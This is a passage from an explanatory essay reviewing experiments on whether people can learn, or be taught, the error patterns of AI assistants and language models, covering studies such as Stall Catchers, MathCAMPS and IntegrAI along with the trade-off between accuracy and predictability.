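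Another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants 60 chances to learn whether people or an AI were better at each of two kinds of maths problem. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems, which had a blue border, and 23% of the high-school problems, which had a green border. The AI solved 66% of both. Participants gave each problem to either a random person or the AI and saw whether the one they chose solved it. They then decided who should solve ten more problems of each colour.

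Giving blue problems to people and green ones to the AI works best, with an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to people. But participants who fully believed that human difficulty applies to the AI would never settle on this division. After seeing the AI beat people on green problems, they would conclude that it has more ability and must beat them on blue problems too.

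When the researchers called the AI "Morgan" and gave it a human-like logo, 55% of participants chose the best division and 34% gave everything to the AI. When they presented it as a "black box", 73% chose the best division and 15% gave everything to the AI. In an earlier, larger sample, people also gave everything to the AI less often when it was presented as a black box, but they did not choose the best division more often. The researchers suspected that those participants had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so they told the later sample the school levels. With fewer than 60 people in each group, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

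Still, most participants learned to use an AI whose failures did not depend on how hard the task was for humans. The coloured borders pointed them to the one feature that mattered, and users of real systems rarely get such help.

They could also gain from an AI that was unlike people. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* notes that a human-like system may be easier to predict but add less to what its user can already do. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 49 of 50 easy cases and 30 of 50 hard ones right. If an AI fails only on 20 of the hard cases, as she would expect, she can accept its advice on the easy cases and get 80 right in total. If it fails only on 20 of the easy cases instead, she can decide all the easy cases herself, accept its advice on the hard ones, and get 99 right. But if those errors lead her to distrust the AI on every case, she will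 work alone and get 79 right.

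## Are the failures of real AI systems regular enough to learn?

In the CAJA game, the experimenters wrote a short rule for when the AI, Marvin, would fail. Nobody writes such a rule for medical classifiers or chatbots, so their errors may follow a rule too long to remember, or hardly any rule.

### An uneven error pattern that few players noticed

In the online game Stall Catchers, volunteers help with Alzheimer's research by watching short videos of blood vessels in the brains of mice and deciding whether the blood in a marked vessel is flowing or has stalled. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, gave 58 players an AI assistant that was right about 75% of the videos. The researchers simulated the assistant instead of using a working classifier so that they could control how many errors of each kind it made. Developers of real classifiers make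 a similar choice when they decide how much evidence the software needs before it reports a stall.

Each player first labelled 60 videos alone. They then labelled 40 with the assistant's advice, learning the correct answer after each one, and another 40 with advice but no feedback. Half of the videos showed stalled vessels. In each set of 40, the assistant made ten errors, which the researchers divided between stalled and flowing vessels in one of three ways. The last three columns show how many players thought at the end that the assistant erred more on stalled vessels, equally on both, or more on flowing ones.

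| Assistant | Stalls missed | False reports of a stall | More on stalled | Equal | More on flowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Reports fewer stalls | 9 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Reports more stalls | 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

With the two uneven assistants, only nine of the 33 players who answered named the right kind of vessel. Another 21 thought the errors were evenly split, and three named the wrong kind. A few players may have learned something, but if the 12 who named a kind had all been guessing, at least nine would have been right about 7% of the time. Across all three conditions, 72% of players said they did not know, or were unsure whether they knew, what types of error the assistant made.

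A Stall Catchers player can't apply the rule "it fails on flowing vessels", because she is still trying to find out whether the vessel is flowing. She can see the assistant's advice, so the rule she could use is "the advice is 'stalled'". This rule is a single literal, the shortest possible length. In each set of 40 videos, the assistant that reported more stalls labelled 28 "stalled", nine of them wrongly, and 12 "flowing", one of them wrongly. Its error probability is therefore 0.32 when the rule holds and 0.08 when it doesn't, a ratio of about four. The ratio was higher in CAJA's two-sided condition, at 5.7, and workers there hardly improved. Stall Catchers players also had only ten errors with feedback to learn from, and the researchers deliberately didn't tell them how the assistant had been tuned.

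Players still rejected more of the wrong advice from the assistant that reported more stalls (68%) than from the one that reported fewer (48%). Inkpen and colleagues think this was because players were better at recognising flowing vessels. Working alone, players labelled 75% of flowing vessels correctly but only 57% of stalled ones, so they could often see that a reported stall was false. Among moderately skilled players, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the assistant that reported more stalls, although there were only eight of them. The other two assistants raised it by about 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

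CAJA's random labels rule out this kind of skill, which can make up for not knowing where the AI tends to fail.

### How much of a model's error fits a pattern?

A language model accepts any text, so someone has to find the patterns in its errors before anyone can judge how simple they are. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a pattern is worth knowing. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that the pattern contains. The error ratio compares wrong answers with right ones inside the pattern:

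coverage = errors in the pattern / all errors

error ratio = errors in the pattern / correct answers in the pattern

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 maths problems wrong, and someone proposes three patterns:

| Pattern | Problems | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 60 | 30 | 30% | 30/30 = 1 |
| Word problems | 500 | 60 | 60% | 60/440 ≈ 0.14 |
| Word problems about fractions of an hour | 5 | 4 | 4% | 4/1 = 4 |

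The "word problems" pattern covers most of the errors, but a user who overrode the model on every word problem would reject 440 correct answers. The pattern about fractions of an hour reliably predicts errors but rarely applies. "Fractions" is the most useful of the three.

The two measures also show how random the errors are. An error ratio of 1 means that P(err|f), the chance of an error where the rule holds, is 0.5. The other 70 errors are spread over 940 problems, so P(err|¬f), the chance of an error where the rule doesn't hold, is about 0.07. Errors are one-sided only when coverage is 100%.

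Stringham and colleagues applied these measures to MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 problems based on 49 standards for American schoolchildren up to about age 14. Each standard describes a skill, such as solving linear equations in one variable. They counted a standard as a failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of the problems for that standard wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such patterns, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which contained 11.2% of its errors. A user who knew that pattern would still have no warning of the other 88.8%.

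Three versions of Claude 3 fit the same trend, with seven patterns each for Haiku and Sonnet and four for the strongest, Opus. The trend might mean that as models get stronger, fewer of their errors fall into patterns a user could learn, but a fixed cutoff would produce it even if the shape of the error boundary never changed. Suppose a weaker model gets 40% of problems wrong in five standards and 10% elsewhere, while a stronger one gets 20% and 5% wrong. Both fail four times as often in those five standards, but the weaker model has five patterns above the cutoff and the stronger one has none. The researchers suggest that finding the rare failures of a very accurate model may require a lower cutoff.

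They also left out one standard, on which accuracy was 0%, because it would have skewed the analysis. But a failure with no exceptions would be the most useful pattern for a user to know. Errors may also follow rules that no school standard describes. All five models are now well behind the best ones, so we can learn little from the counts about how regular current models' errors are.

Other researchers have looked at simpler cues, such as subject area and prompt length. According to *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), subject area is a poor guide to where language models predict outcomes well, because their performance varies widely between tasks based on the same dataset. A user who concluded that a model is good with health data would therefore often be wrong. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that models fail more on problems with longer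 prompts. Users can easily see how long a prompt is, but an association across many problems may be too weak to tell them which answers to check.

### Do models fail where people do?

Users tend to expect an AI to fail on whatever people find hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether this expectation holds for 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They gave the models additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text. They scored each item's difficulty as the percentage of people expected to fail it.

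Models gave fewer correct answers as questions became harder for people, but almost none had a range of easy questions on which it was fully reliable. The main exception was GPT-4 on easy science questions. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5-turbo were mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Human difficulty therefore helped predict when these models would fail, but they still missed some easy questions and answered some hard ones correctly.

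More recent models seem to follow human difficulty less closely. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 maths problems from the Korean university entrance exam, with official error rates based on hundreds of thousands of candidates. These error rates explained 27% of the variation between problems in the models' average accuracy when the models answered straight away, and 18% when they reasoned first. Models with nearly the same score could also have opposite weaknesses, with one failing on problems that candidates found hard and another on problems they found easy. The best result, from Gemini 3 Pro, was 99.4%, or about two mistakes, which is too few to form a pattern.

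*The Shared Word* (2026) reports a similar result for Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. Someone who overrode it on all 43 would reject about 31 correct answers. The researchers looked through these puzzles and found no single reason for the model's success.

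In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and language models tended to make similar errors in everyday reasoning. However, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than people (90% and 87%, compared with 71%) and matched people's responses less closely. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 between human and model accuracy on deliberately confusing code, but only for small reasoning models. Other small models showed almost no correlation.

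*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI grading of short answers, found no reliable link between how well human graders agreed with each other and how well models agreed with the human graders. This is weaker evidence because graders may disagree over a vague marking scheme even when the question is easy.

How hard a task is for humans seems to predict failure better for weaker models than for the stronger ones people now use. However, the tasks tested differ too much for a direct comparison, and a model that makes few errors leaves little variation to explain.

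### Predictable to a program, but not to a person

Errors that look random to a user may still be predictable. *PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark that pairs a language model with an "assessor", a separate program that predicts whether the model will succeed on a question before the model sees it. The benchmark rewards pairs in which the model performs well and the assessor predicts well. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites an earlier assessor that worked across more than 100 tasks and predicted success more accurately than the models' own confidence did. It also cites Nicholas Carlini's finding that people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance.

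A program can also use information from inside the model to predict errors. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) recorded a model's internal activity after it had read a question but before it began to answer. A weighted sum of the recorded values partly predicted whether the answer would be right. The difficulty measured this way differed systematically from human judgments of difficulty.

Such errors have some regularity, but the rule that predicts them is not simple in any sense that helps a user. She can't see the model's internal activity, and even if she could, she couldn't do the calculation. The errors are therefore more random given the information she has than given the information available to the program, just as they were for the doctor who couldn't see her patients' sodium levels.

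The program could give the user its prediction as a confidence score. Asking the model itself how likely it is to succeed is less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it, and every model overestimated its success rate. The models did not use step-by-step reasoning in these tests, so models that reason first might do better.

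### The same prompt, a different result

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may succeed at a task today and fail at it tomorrow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term "outcome consistency" for how reliably a system gets the same result on repeated attempts. When outcomes are inconsistent, even a user who knows everything about the input can't be sure whether the model will fail.

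An agent's overall score can stay the same even when its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate software, GPT-5 mini attempted 278 tasks twice, working only from images of the screen. It passed 52.5% of them in each run, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. If every task had been equally hard, with a 52.5% chance of success, about half of the outcomes would have changed. So success depended mainly on the task, but chance also played a considerable part.

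Some failures are consistent. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether models could follow coloured paths through an image and list eight colours in the right order. When a model failed twice on the same image, it gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. There are so many possible sequences that two wrong answers would rarely match by chance.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into consistent and inconsistent parts. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question and used a standard formula from statistics:

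error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of an AI's error, such as always choosing the same wrong option. Variance is the inconsistent part, such as choosing a different option each time. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

This share grew as models reasoned for longer. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but errors were much less consistent in the longer attempts. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but often less consistent errors on the hardest questions.

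In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) objected that the incoherence measure can rise simply because a model becomes more accurate. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine gets the maximum incoherence score of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets only 0.125. They reanalysed data from three model families and found that larger models gave conflicting answers to the same question less often, even on the hardest questions.

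Both findings can be true. Suppose a small model always fails on 40 of 100 questions and fails half the time on another 20. It makes 50 errors on average, and 10 of them (20%) come from the questions it fails inconsistently. A larger model always fails on two questions and fails half the time on ten. It makes seven errors on average, and five of them (71%) come from the questions it fails inconsistently. The larger model is inconsistent on fewer questions, but those questions produce most of its errors. The objection matters less for the comparison of longer and shorter reasoning, where accuracy was about the same.

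A model's errors can be consistent on each question and still be hard to learn. A model might always fail on the same 40 questions even though they have nothing in common. Its error boundary would then be deterministic but not parsimonious, and a user who asks a new question each time would learn little from past failures.

Inconsistent errors are harder to predict than consistent ones but easier to catch. If a user asks a factual question twice and gets conflicting answers, at least one is wrong. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. A consistent error will usually recur when the question is repeated, so the user needs to recognise the kind of question that causes it.

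### Failures that pass without comment

People can learn a pattern of failures only if they find out when the AI was wrong. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the conversations and identified a failure, such as a wrong answer or a misunderstood request, in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Users reacted in another 12%, and in the remaining 9% they reacted to some problems but not others.

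A second AI model, GPT-5.4, agreed with 94% of these classifications in a sample of 10,000 conversations, although both models could make the same mistakes. If the figures are roughly right, a company that relies on complaints and corrections will miss most failures.

The 79% figure doesn't show how many failures users missed, because Potts and Sudhof call a failure invisible if the user "did not catch it or react to it", which includes users who noticed a problem and said nothing. In 63% of all conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, 50% of failures had no overt sign. The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing before the problem is solved. Some of these users probably left because they noticed the answer was bad.

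The researchers also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to newer models. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible. But the people who wrote the requests never saw the new answers, so we can't tell from this whether users notice newer models' errors.

Zhou and colleagues tested more directly whether people notice errors, by asking them to judge whether models' answers were correct. People often overlooked errors on difficult questions, and they did not reliably catch them even on easy ones.

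Missed errors make a model seem safer than it is. In the made-up maths example, the model gets half of the fraction problems wrong and about 7% of the others. A user who notices one error in five would think it fails on about 10% of fraction problems and 1.5% of the rest. She might still see that the model does worse on fractions, but she would need about five times as many problems to notice the same number of errors. She might also decide that 10% is low enough to accept every answer.

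A user's mental model will also be wrong if she notices some kinds of error more than others. Potts and Sudhof found that, among the ten most common subjects, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where mistakes are often easy to verify. Suppose a model gets 10% of a user's programming questions and 30% of her history questions wrong. If she notices half of the programming errors but only one in 20 of the history errors, the model will seem to her to fail on 5% of programming questions and 1.5% of history questions. She would be more careful with its code than with its answers about history, which are wrong three times as often.

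## Can users be taught the failure pattern instead of discovering it?

Workers in the CAJA game had to discover Marvin's failure rule from its mistakes. A developer who already knows the rule could tell users at the start. A worker who knows from round one that Marvin fails on red squares and small circles doesn't have to search through the possible pairs of conjunctions. But she still has to remember the rule and match it to each new case. That is easy when the rule is about red squares, but harder when it is about "sociology" and the new case is a question about ethics.

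Ideally, developers would fix the failures they know about, but Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) point out in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that this is often difficult. Fixing one failure in a neural network can cause others, and the data needed for a fix can be expensive or hard to find.

### An AI teammate with planted failures

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which people played the strategy game StarCraft II with an AI helper. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded the study as part of a programme on AI systems that can explain their behaviour. Players commanded soldiers called Marines against waves of enemies and could choose when to use the AI.

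The researchers built the AI to fail in specific situations, which came up in about a third of the waves. In these situations, its Marines stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. In one version, this happened whenever an enemy was in the bottom-left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines.

This rule joins two conditions with "and", so it is as short as "small and circle". But few players would think to check whether the number of Marines was odd. Oddness is also hard to discover from examples. Shepard's Type VI rule, the hardest of the six, covers exactly the objects that have an odd number of three properties. Teaching can therefore give people a feature they would not have considered, as well as the rule that uses it.

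After a game, players watched a replay and could select any of the AI's actions to see what would have changed it. In one example from XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, the AI would have moved to a different location if there had been more than two enemies in the top half of the screen. A separate model of the AI's behaviour, over 99% accurate on test data, produced the explanations. An experimenter guided players through the explanations, asking them to read the text aloud and reflect on its meaning. Players also saw contrasting examples of the AI doing well and badly.

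The researchers measured how people played alone, with the AI before any explanations, and with the AI afterwards. Players' mental models and scores didn't improve significantly without explanations. With explanations, both improved, and players were better at choosing when to use the AI. Many also began to steer the game away from situations where the AI failed. For example, they positioned their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom-left quadrant so that the AI could keep fighting. CAJA workers couldn't do this because they had no control over the objects on the assembly line.

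It is hard to judge how much the explanations helped. Druce and colleagues don't report the number of participants or the size of the improvements. *CAMEL*, a summary by Charles River Analytics, the company that led the project, lists the same findings without figures. If the same people played under all three conditions in that order, practice could explain some of the gain. The guided tutorial may also have helped more than the explanations.

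Other studies of explanations have had mixed results. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 22 participants worked with an AI that looked for pedestrians in images. Charles River Analytics reports that explanations increased their trust in the AI but did not help them predict what it would do. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants who saw a diagram of the causes behind an AI's individual decisions in a strategy game answered questions about it more accurately.

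### Understanding an explanation and rejecting it

Some StarCraft players understood a correct explanation of the AI's failures but didn't believe it. They told the researchers it "made no sense", because a human would never fail that way. Telling people a rule therefore doesn't guarantee they will adopt it. In Bayesian terms, these players' prior probability for the rule was too low for even a consistent explanation to persuade them.

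Others saw a few bad failures, declared the AI "terrible" and were reluctant to use it at all, although it did well in about two-thirds of the waves. The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II, and the AI opponents in commercial games rarely fail so badly. Many also described the AI as if it were a person. One said it was "scared of the big enemies", and players sometimes credited it with goals and tactics even when it was only attacking the nearest enemy.

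According to Druce and colleagues, contrasting examples and consistent explanations in the language of the game helped correct such beliefs. They don't report how many players still held them at the end.

### Learning the pattern from chosen examples

A teacher can also choose examples that make the pattern easier to find and let users state it themselves. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tested this with questions about Wikipedia passages. They divided the questions into 11 topics, such as football and music, and simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others, so the failure rule was a list of topics.

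Fifty participants each worked through nine examples on different topics. After each one, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer, two further examples and a list of typical words, then wrote down a lesson. They could consult these lessons during a test of 15 questions. For each question, they either answered it themselves or let the AI answer, without first seeing its answer.

Only 25 participants wrote the correct lessons. Another 14 focused on the type of question or defined the topic too broadly or too narrowly. For example, one wrote that the AI was good at "people" when the correct topic was musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant.

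The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their words matched the correct answer. Participants who wrote correct lessons averaged 62.8, and the rest averaged 53.5, but the lessons may not have caused the difference. The AI was right on seven of the 15 questions, so people who chose at random when to use it would score about 47 on the questions they gave it. Participants with correct lessons scored only 53 on the questions they gave it, although someone who used the AI only on its good topics would have scored 100. Most of their advantage came from questions they answered themselves, where they scored 74 and the others scored 61. They may just have been more careful readers, which would also explain why they wrote better lessons.

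Overall, the taught group did no better than 50 untaught people (58.2 compared with 57.6). The comparison somewhat favors the untaught group, who could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Still, half of the taught group didn't learn the rule, even though it had no exceptions and the examples were chosen to reveal it. Those who did learn it often failed to apply it.

### Descriptions beside each case

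Cabrera and colleagues showed some participants an on-screen description of the AI's failures whenever it applied, such as a note that the AI was only 20% accurate on this type of review. These participants didn't have to remember the rule or match it to cases. Each of the 225 participants did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. In each task, a third worked alone, a third had advice from a simulated AI, and a third had both the advice and the descriptions.

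Each participant with the AI saw it make the same number of errors:

| Type of case | Cases | AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 1 |
| First described group, such as reviews of under 50 words | 5 | 3 |
| Second described group, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks | 5 | 4 |

In the terms used for CAJA, the AI's errors had the pair (0.05, 0.7), so they were two-sided but rare outside the rule.

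In the review and bird tasks, participants with descriptions were significantly more accurate than those who worked alone, but not significantly more accurate than those who had the AI without descriptions. There was no overall difference in the satellite task, probably because people were already about 90% accurate without help.

The descriptions helped most clearly in telling two kinds of woodpecker apart. Participants who saw only the AI's advice did worse on these birds than people with no AI, because they trusted advice that was usually wrong. Those who also saw the descriptions avoided this drop in performance.

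In the review task, the descriptions made no significant difference on the reviews they applied to. The researchers suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. Yet the only possible answers were "truthful" and "deceptive", so a participant who reversed the AI's answer on all ten of these reviews would have got seven right, compared with three for someone who always followed it. People apparently didn't infer that they should reverse the answer, so the descriptions would have been more useful if they had recommended it.

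Cabrera and colleagues found that descriptions helped more consistently on ordinary cases. Participants seemed to rely on the AI more when they could see that its problems were limited to certain groups. The evidence for this is weak, because participants with and without descriptions did not differ significantly on ordinary cases. Participants with descriptions also rated the AI as no more trustworthy or helpful than those without them did.

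People needed some practice even with the descriptions in front of them. In the review task, they started about as accurate as people who had only the AI's advice, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points per review.

### Letting software write the rules

In Cabrera's experiment, the researchers chose the failure groups themselves. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a method called IntegrAI that finds such groups automatically. It has four steps:

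1. Researchers record how people do a task alone and when they choose to rely on the AI.
2. Software represents each case as a list of numbers, so that similar cases are close together. It then searches for groups of cases in which people would do better by relying on the AI more, or less.
3. A language model describes each group. The software looks for cases that fit the description but lie outside the group, and for cases inside it that don't fit. The language model uses these to improve the description.
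4. New users work through an example from each group, see whether they and the AI were right, and read the description with a recommendation to use or ignore the AI.

For one group of road images, the first description mentioned highways at night in various weather. It left out that the roads were empty, because the image captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After the software found a near match, a night-time street full of cars, the language model added that the highway was uncongested.

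The researchers tested the method with about 50 people per condition. In one task, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road images. Those who had the AI but no lessons were 77.2% accurate, and those who had lessons were 82.6% accurate, a significant difference (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). The AI alone was 79.0% accurate.

It is less clear whether the rules themselves caused this improvement. Another group practised on examples chosen by a different method, without descriptions, and reached 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues note that this result was not significantly better than having no lessons, and take it as evidence that familiarity with the task doesn't explain the gain. But the two trained groups differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

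In the other task, participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with help from GPT-3.5-turbo. Lessons did not improve accuracy, which was 75.0% without them and 74.4% with them. Participants who saw recommendations beside the questions but had no lessons were 69.8% accurate, though this drop was not significant after correction. They also took about six seconds longer per question.

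Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons for the result on MMLU. People working alone were right only 52.8% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the AI, so they could rarely improve on its answer. Each AI answer also came with a one-sentence explanation and sometimes a statement of uncertainty, which may already have warned people when to be careful.

### How accurate were the descriptions?

Stringham and colleagues looked for another cause and first ruled out a lack of patterns to teach. GPT-3.5-turbo's error ratio, the number of wrong answers for each right one, was above their cutoff of 0.5 in all five of MMLU's maths subjects and in two of its health subjects.

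They then tested whether automatic methods could find patterns they already knew about from the labels in MMLU and MathCAMPS. IntegrAI and a method called Mapper graphs group similar questions, and a language model then describes each group. Direct prompting gives a language model all the wrong answers and asks what the questions have in common. D5 also shows the language model questions the AI got right.

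Another language model rated how well the descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its ratings of the direct method's descriptions were close to a human's. The table covers up to seven combinations of model and dataset, when the methods had access to the questions but not the model's reasoning.

| Method | Average rating | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
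| Direct prompting | 3.6 | 2.9 and 4.5 |
| Mapper graphs | 3.2 | 1.7 and 4.5 |
| D5 | 3.0 | 2.4 and 3.4 |
| IntegrAI | 2.9 | 2.4 and 3.1 |

The researchers found in their own check that a description rated 4 usually has enough detail to teach, while one rated 3 often leaves out something important and may mislead. For example, IntegrAI's description of errors in abstract algebra, "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", was rated 3. The description from direct prompting mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups and was rated 4. A student could apply the second description to a new question much more reliably.

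Inaccurate descriptions may therefore explain part of the disappointing result on MMLU. But the ratings measure only whether a method finds the known patterns, not whether it also reports false ones. Direct prompting is especially prone to reporting false patterns because its input contains only wrong answers. If half of all the questions are word problems and the AI does equally well on the rest, about half of its errors will be on word problems, and the method could report "word problems" as a weakness.

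### Anticipating failures after teaching

Stringham and colleagues also suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure of whether teaching worked. For each of 20 multiple-choice questions, they asked 20 participants whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. Participants then studied IntegrAI's descriptions for MMLU and answered the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved (p = 0.0009), and the average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations.

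The results varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| Questions that fit no description | 0% | 63% |

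The descriptions named almost all the subjects that improved and none of the four that got worse. Participants may have treated moral scenarios as sociology, in which the AI usually did well, and so stopped expecting it to fail. They may also have applied a description about quantitative maths questions to statistics and machine learning. Both would be over-general mental models, like a CAJA player's distrust of all small shapes, but here they would come from applying what was taught to the wrong subjects.

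The overall improvement is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. Five of the 20 questions fitted none of the descriptions, and the correct response to these was apparently to be uncertain. Participants couldn't have known this before reading any descriptions, and they scored 0% on these questions. They later scored 63%, which would by itself raise the average over all 20 questions by about 16 percentage points. The overall gain was 11 points for participants with a graduate-level background in computer science and 20 points for the others, so most of the gain may have come from these five questions.

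Stringham and colleagues also say the test scored people on whether they chose the correct option according to the training. It therefore measured whether people could apply the descriptions. If the descriptions are inaccurate, that is not quite the same as predicting the AI's errors.

Using the same questions twice is a smaller problem. Participants got no feedback on their first answers, so they couldn't have memorised the right ones. But nobody answered the questions twice without being taught, and some people might have improved just by thinking about them again.

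The participants were also unusual. The researchers first tried recruiting online, but in their last pilot test they trusted only two of six people to have understood the task, so they recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends instead. Ordinary users might pay less attention and learn less. But participants without a graduate-level computing background gained more, perhaps because they started out knowing less about language models. With 20 people in total, this difference is uncertain.

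### Why better predictions may not improve decisions

A user can predict an AI's failures perfectly and still not benefit. Let h be the chance that she answers a question correctly on her own, and p the chance that the AI gets it wrong. Answering it herself improves her accuracy only if

h > 1 − p

At an error ratio of 0.5, the AI is right two-thirds of the time. The participants who worked alone on MMLU were right 53% of the time. If they were also right 53% of the time on the questions in such a pattern, overriding the AI would lower their accuracy on those questions by 14 points. They would benefit only if the AI was right less than 53% of the time, which corresponds to an error ratio above about 0.9. Someone guessing at random among four options would do better to follow the AI even when it is wrong 70% of the time.

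In CAJA, h is always 1 because the compute button never fails, so a worker who predicts a failure can always avoid it. Outside the game, a user who expects a failure may be able to look up the answer or ask a colleague. As Stringham and colleagues note, it is still unclear how best to guide people who know they shouldn't rely on the AI but can't do the task themselves.

Team accuracy can also rise even if people don't get better at handling the AI's failures. In Cabrera's review task, participants with descriptions were more accurate overall than people working alone, but not on the reviews the descriptions covered. Experimenters should ask people to predict failures to find out what they have learned, and measure their decisions to find out whether it helped.

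### Teaching long rules and random ones

None of these experiments varied the length of the rule or the randomness of the errors while keeping the task the same, so any conclusion about how these two properties affect teaching is an inference.

A long rule should be less of a disadvantage when users are told it, because they don't have to search for it. But each additional conjunction is another group to remember and look out for, and additional literals could cause mistakes. Suppose a doctor judges each condition correctly nine times out of ten, and her mistakes are independent. She will recognise 81% of the patients who satisfy a rule with two conditions, but 66% of those who satisfy a rule with four. Fewer conditions, or conditions that are easier to judge, would help her.

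Software can take over this work by showing a warning whenever the rule applies, as in Cabrera's experiment. The length of the rule then hardly matters to the user. But the software can do this only if it has the information the rule depends on. If a readmission score is unreliable for patients who live alone, and the hospital's records don't include whether a patient lives alone, the doctor has to remember the rule and apply it herself.

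Teaching can't make random errors predictable, so even a worker who knows the rule from the start would earn far less with CAJA's two-sided errors than with one-sided ones. But teaching may help her learn more in the two-sided case, because workers made the least progress there on their own.

She would also need to keep following the rule after seeing it fail. If she doesn't expect exceptions, she might conclude her instructions were wrong. Telling her both error rates in advance could prevent that. But some StarCraft players rejected correct, consistent explanations, so a rule with frequent exceptions might be even harder to believe.

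## Is a more predictable AI worth a loss of accuracy?

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues advise developers of AI systems that assist human decisions to keep error boundaries simple, make errors less random, use fewer features, and avoid updates that cause new errors on cases where users have learned to trust the system.

Each recommendation has some experimental support. Workers in the CAJA game earned more when the failure rule had one conjunction instead of two, when errors were one-sided, and when they saw fewer features, although these results have other possible explanations. A separate experiment tested updates. The advice on features goes further than the evidence. It includes removing features from the AI itself if they add little to its accuracy, but the experiment changed only which features workers could see. Hiding a feature from users doesn't make the AI less accurate,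 but its errors will look more random if they depend on that feature.

The researchers also infer that a negligible loss of accuracy can often bring a larger gain in team performance. Their experiments on simplicity and randomness didn't test this, because none compared a predictable AI with one that was more accurate but less predictable.

### What knowing the failures is worth

CAJA's payoffs show when such a trade would make sense. Suppose Model A is 90% accurate and nobody can foresee its errors. Model B is only 85% accurate, but all its errors fall in one recognisable region, such as small circles. Accepting correct advice earns 4 cents, accepting wrong advice loses 16, and overriding earns nothing. A user who always accepts Model A's advice earns an average of

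0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2.0 cents per case

The table compares this with Model B, and repeats the comparison with a penalty of only 4 cents for accepting wrong advice.

| Payoffs for right and wrong advice | Model A | Model B, region unknown | Model B, region known |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 and −16 cents | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| +4 and −4 cents | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

Most users will know the region only partly. Let a and b be the error rates of Models A and B, g the gain from accepting correct advice, and L the loss from accepting wrong advice. If the user never overrides Model B needlessly, she earns more with it than with Model A once she overrides more than this share of its failures:

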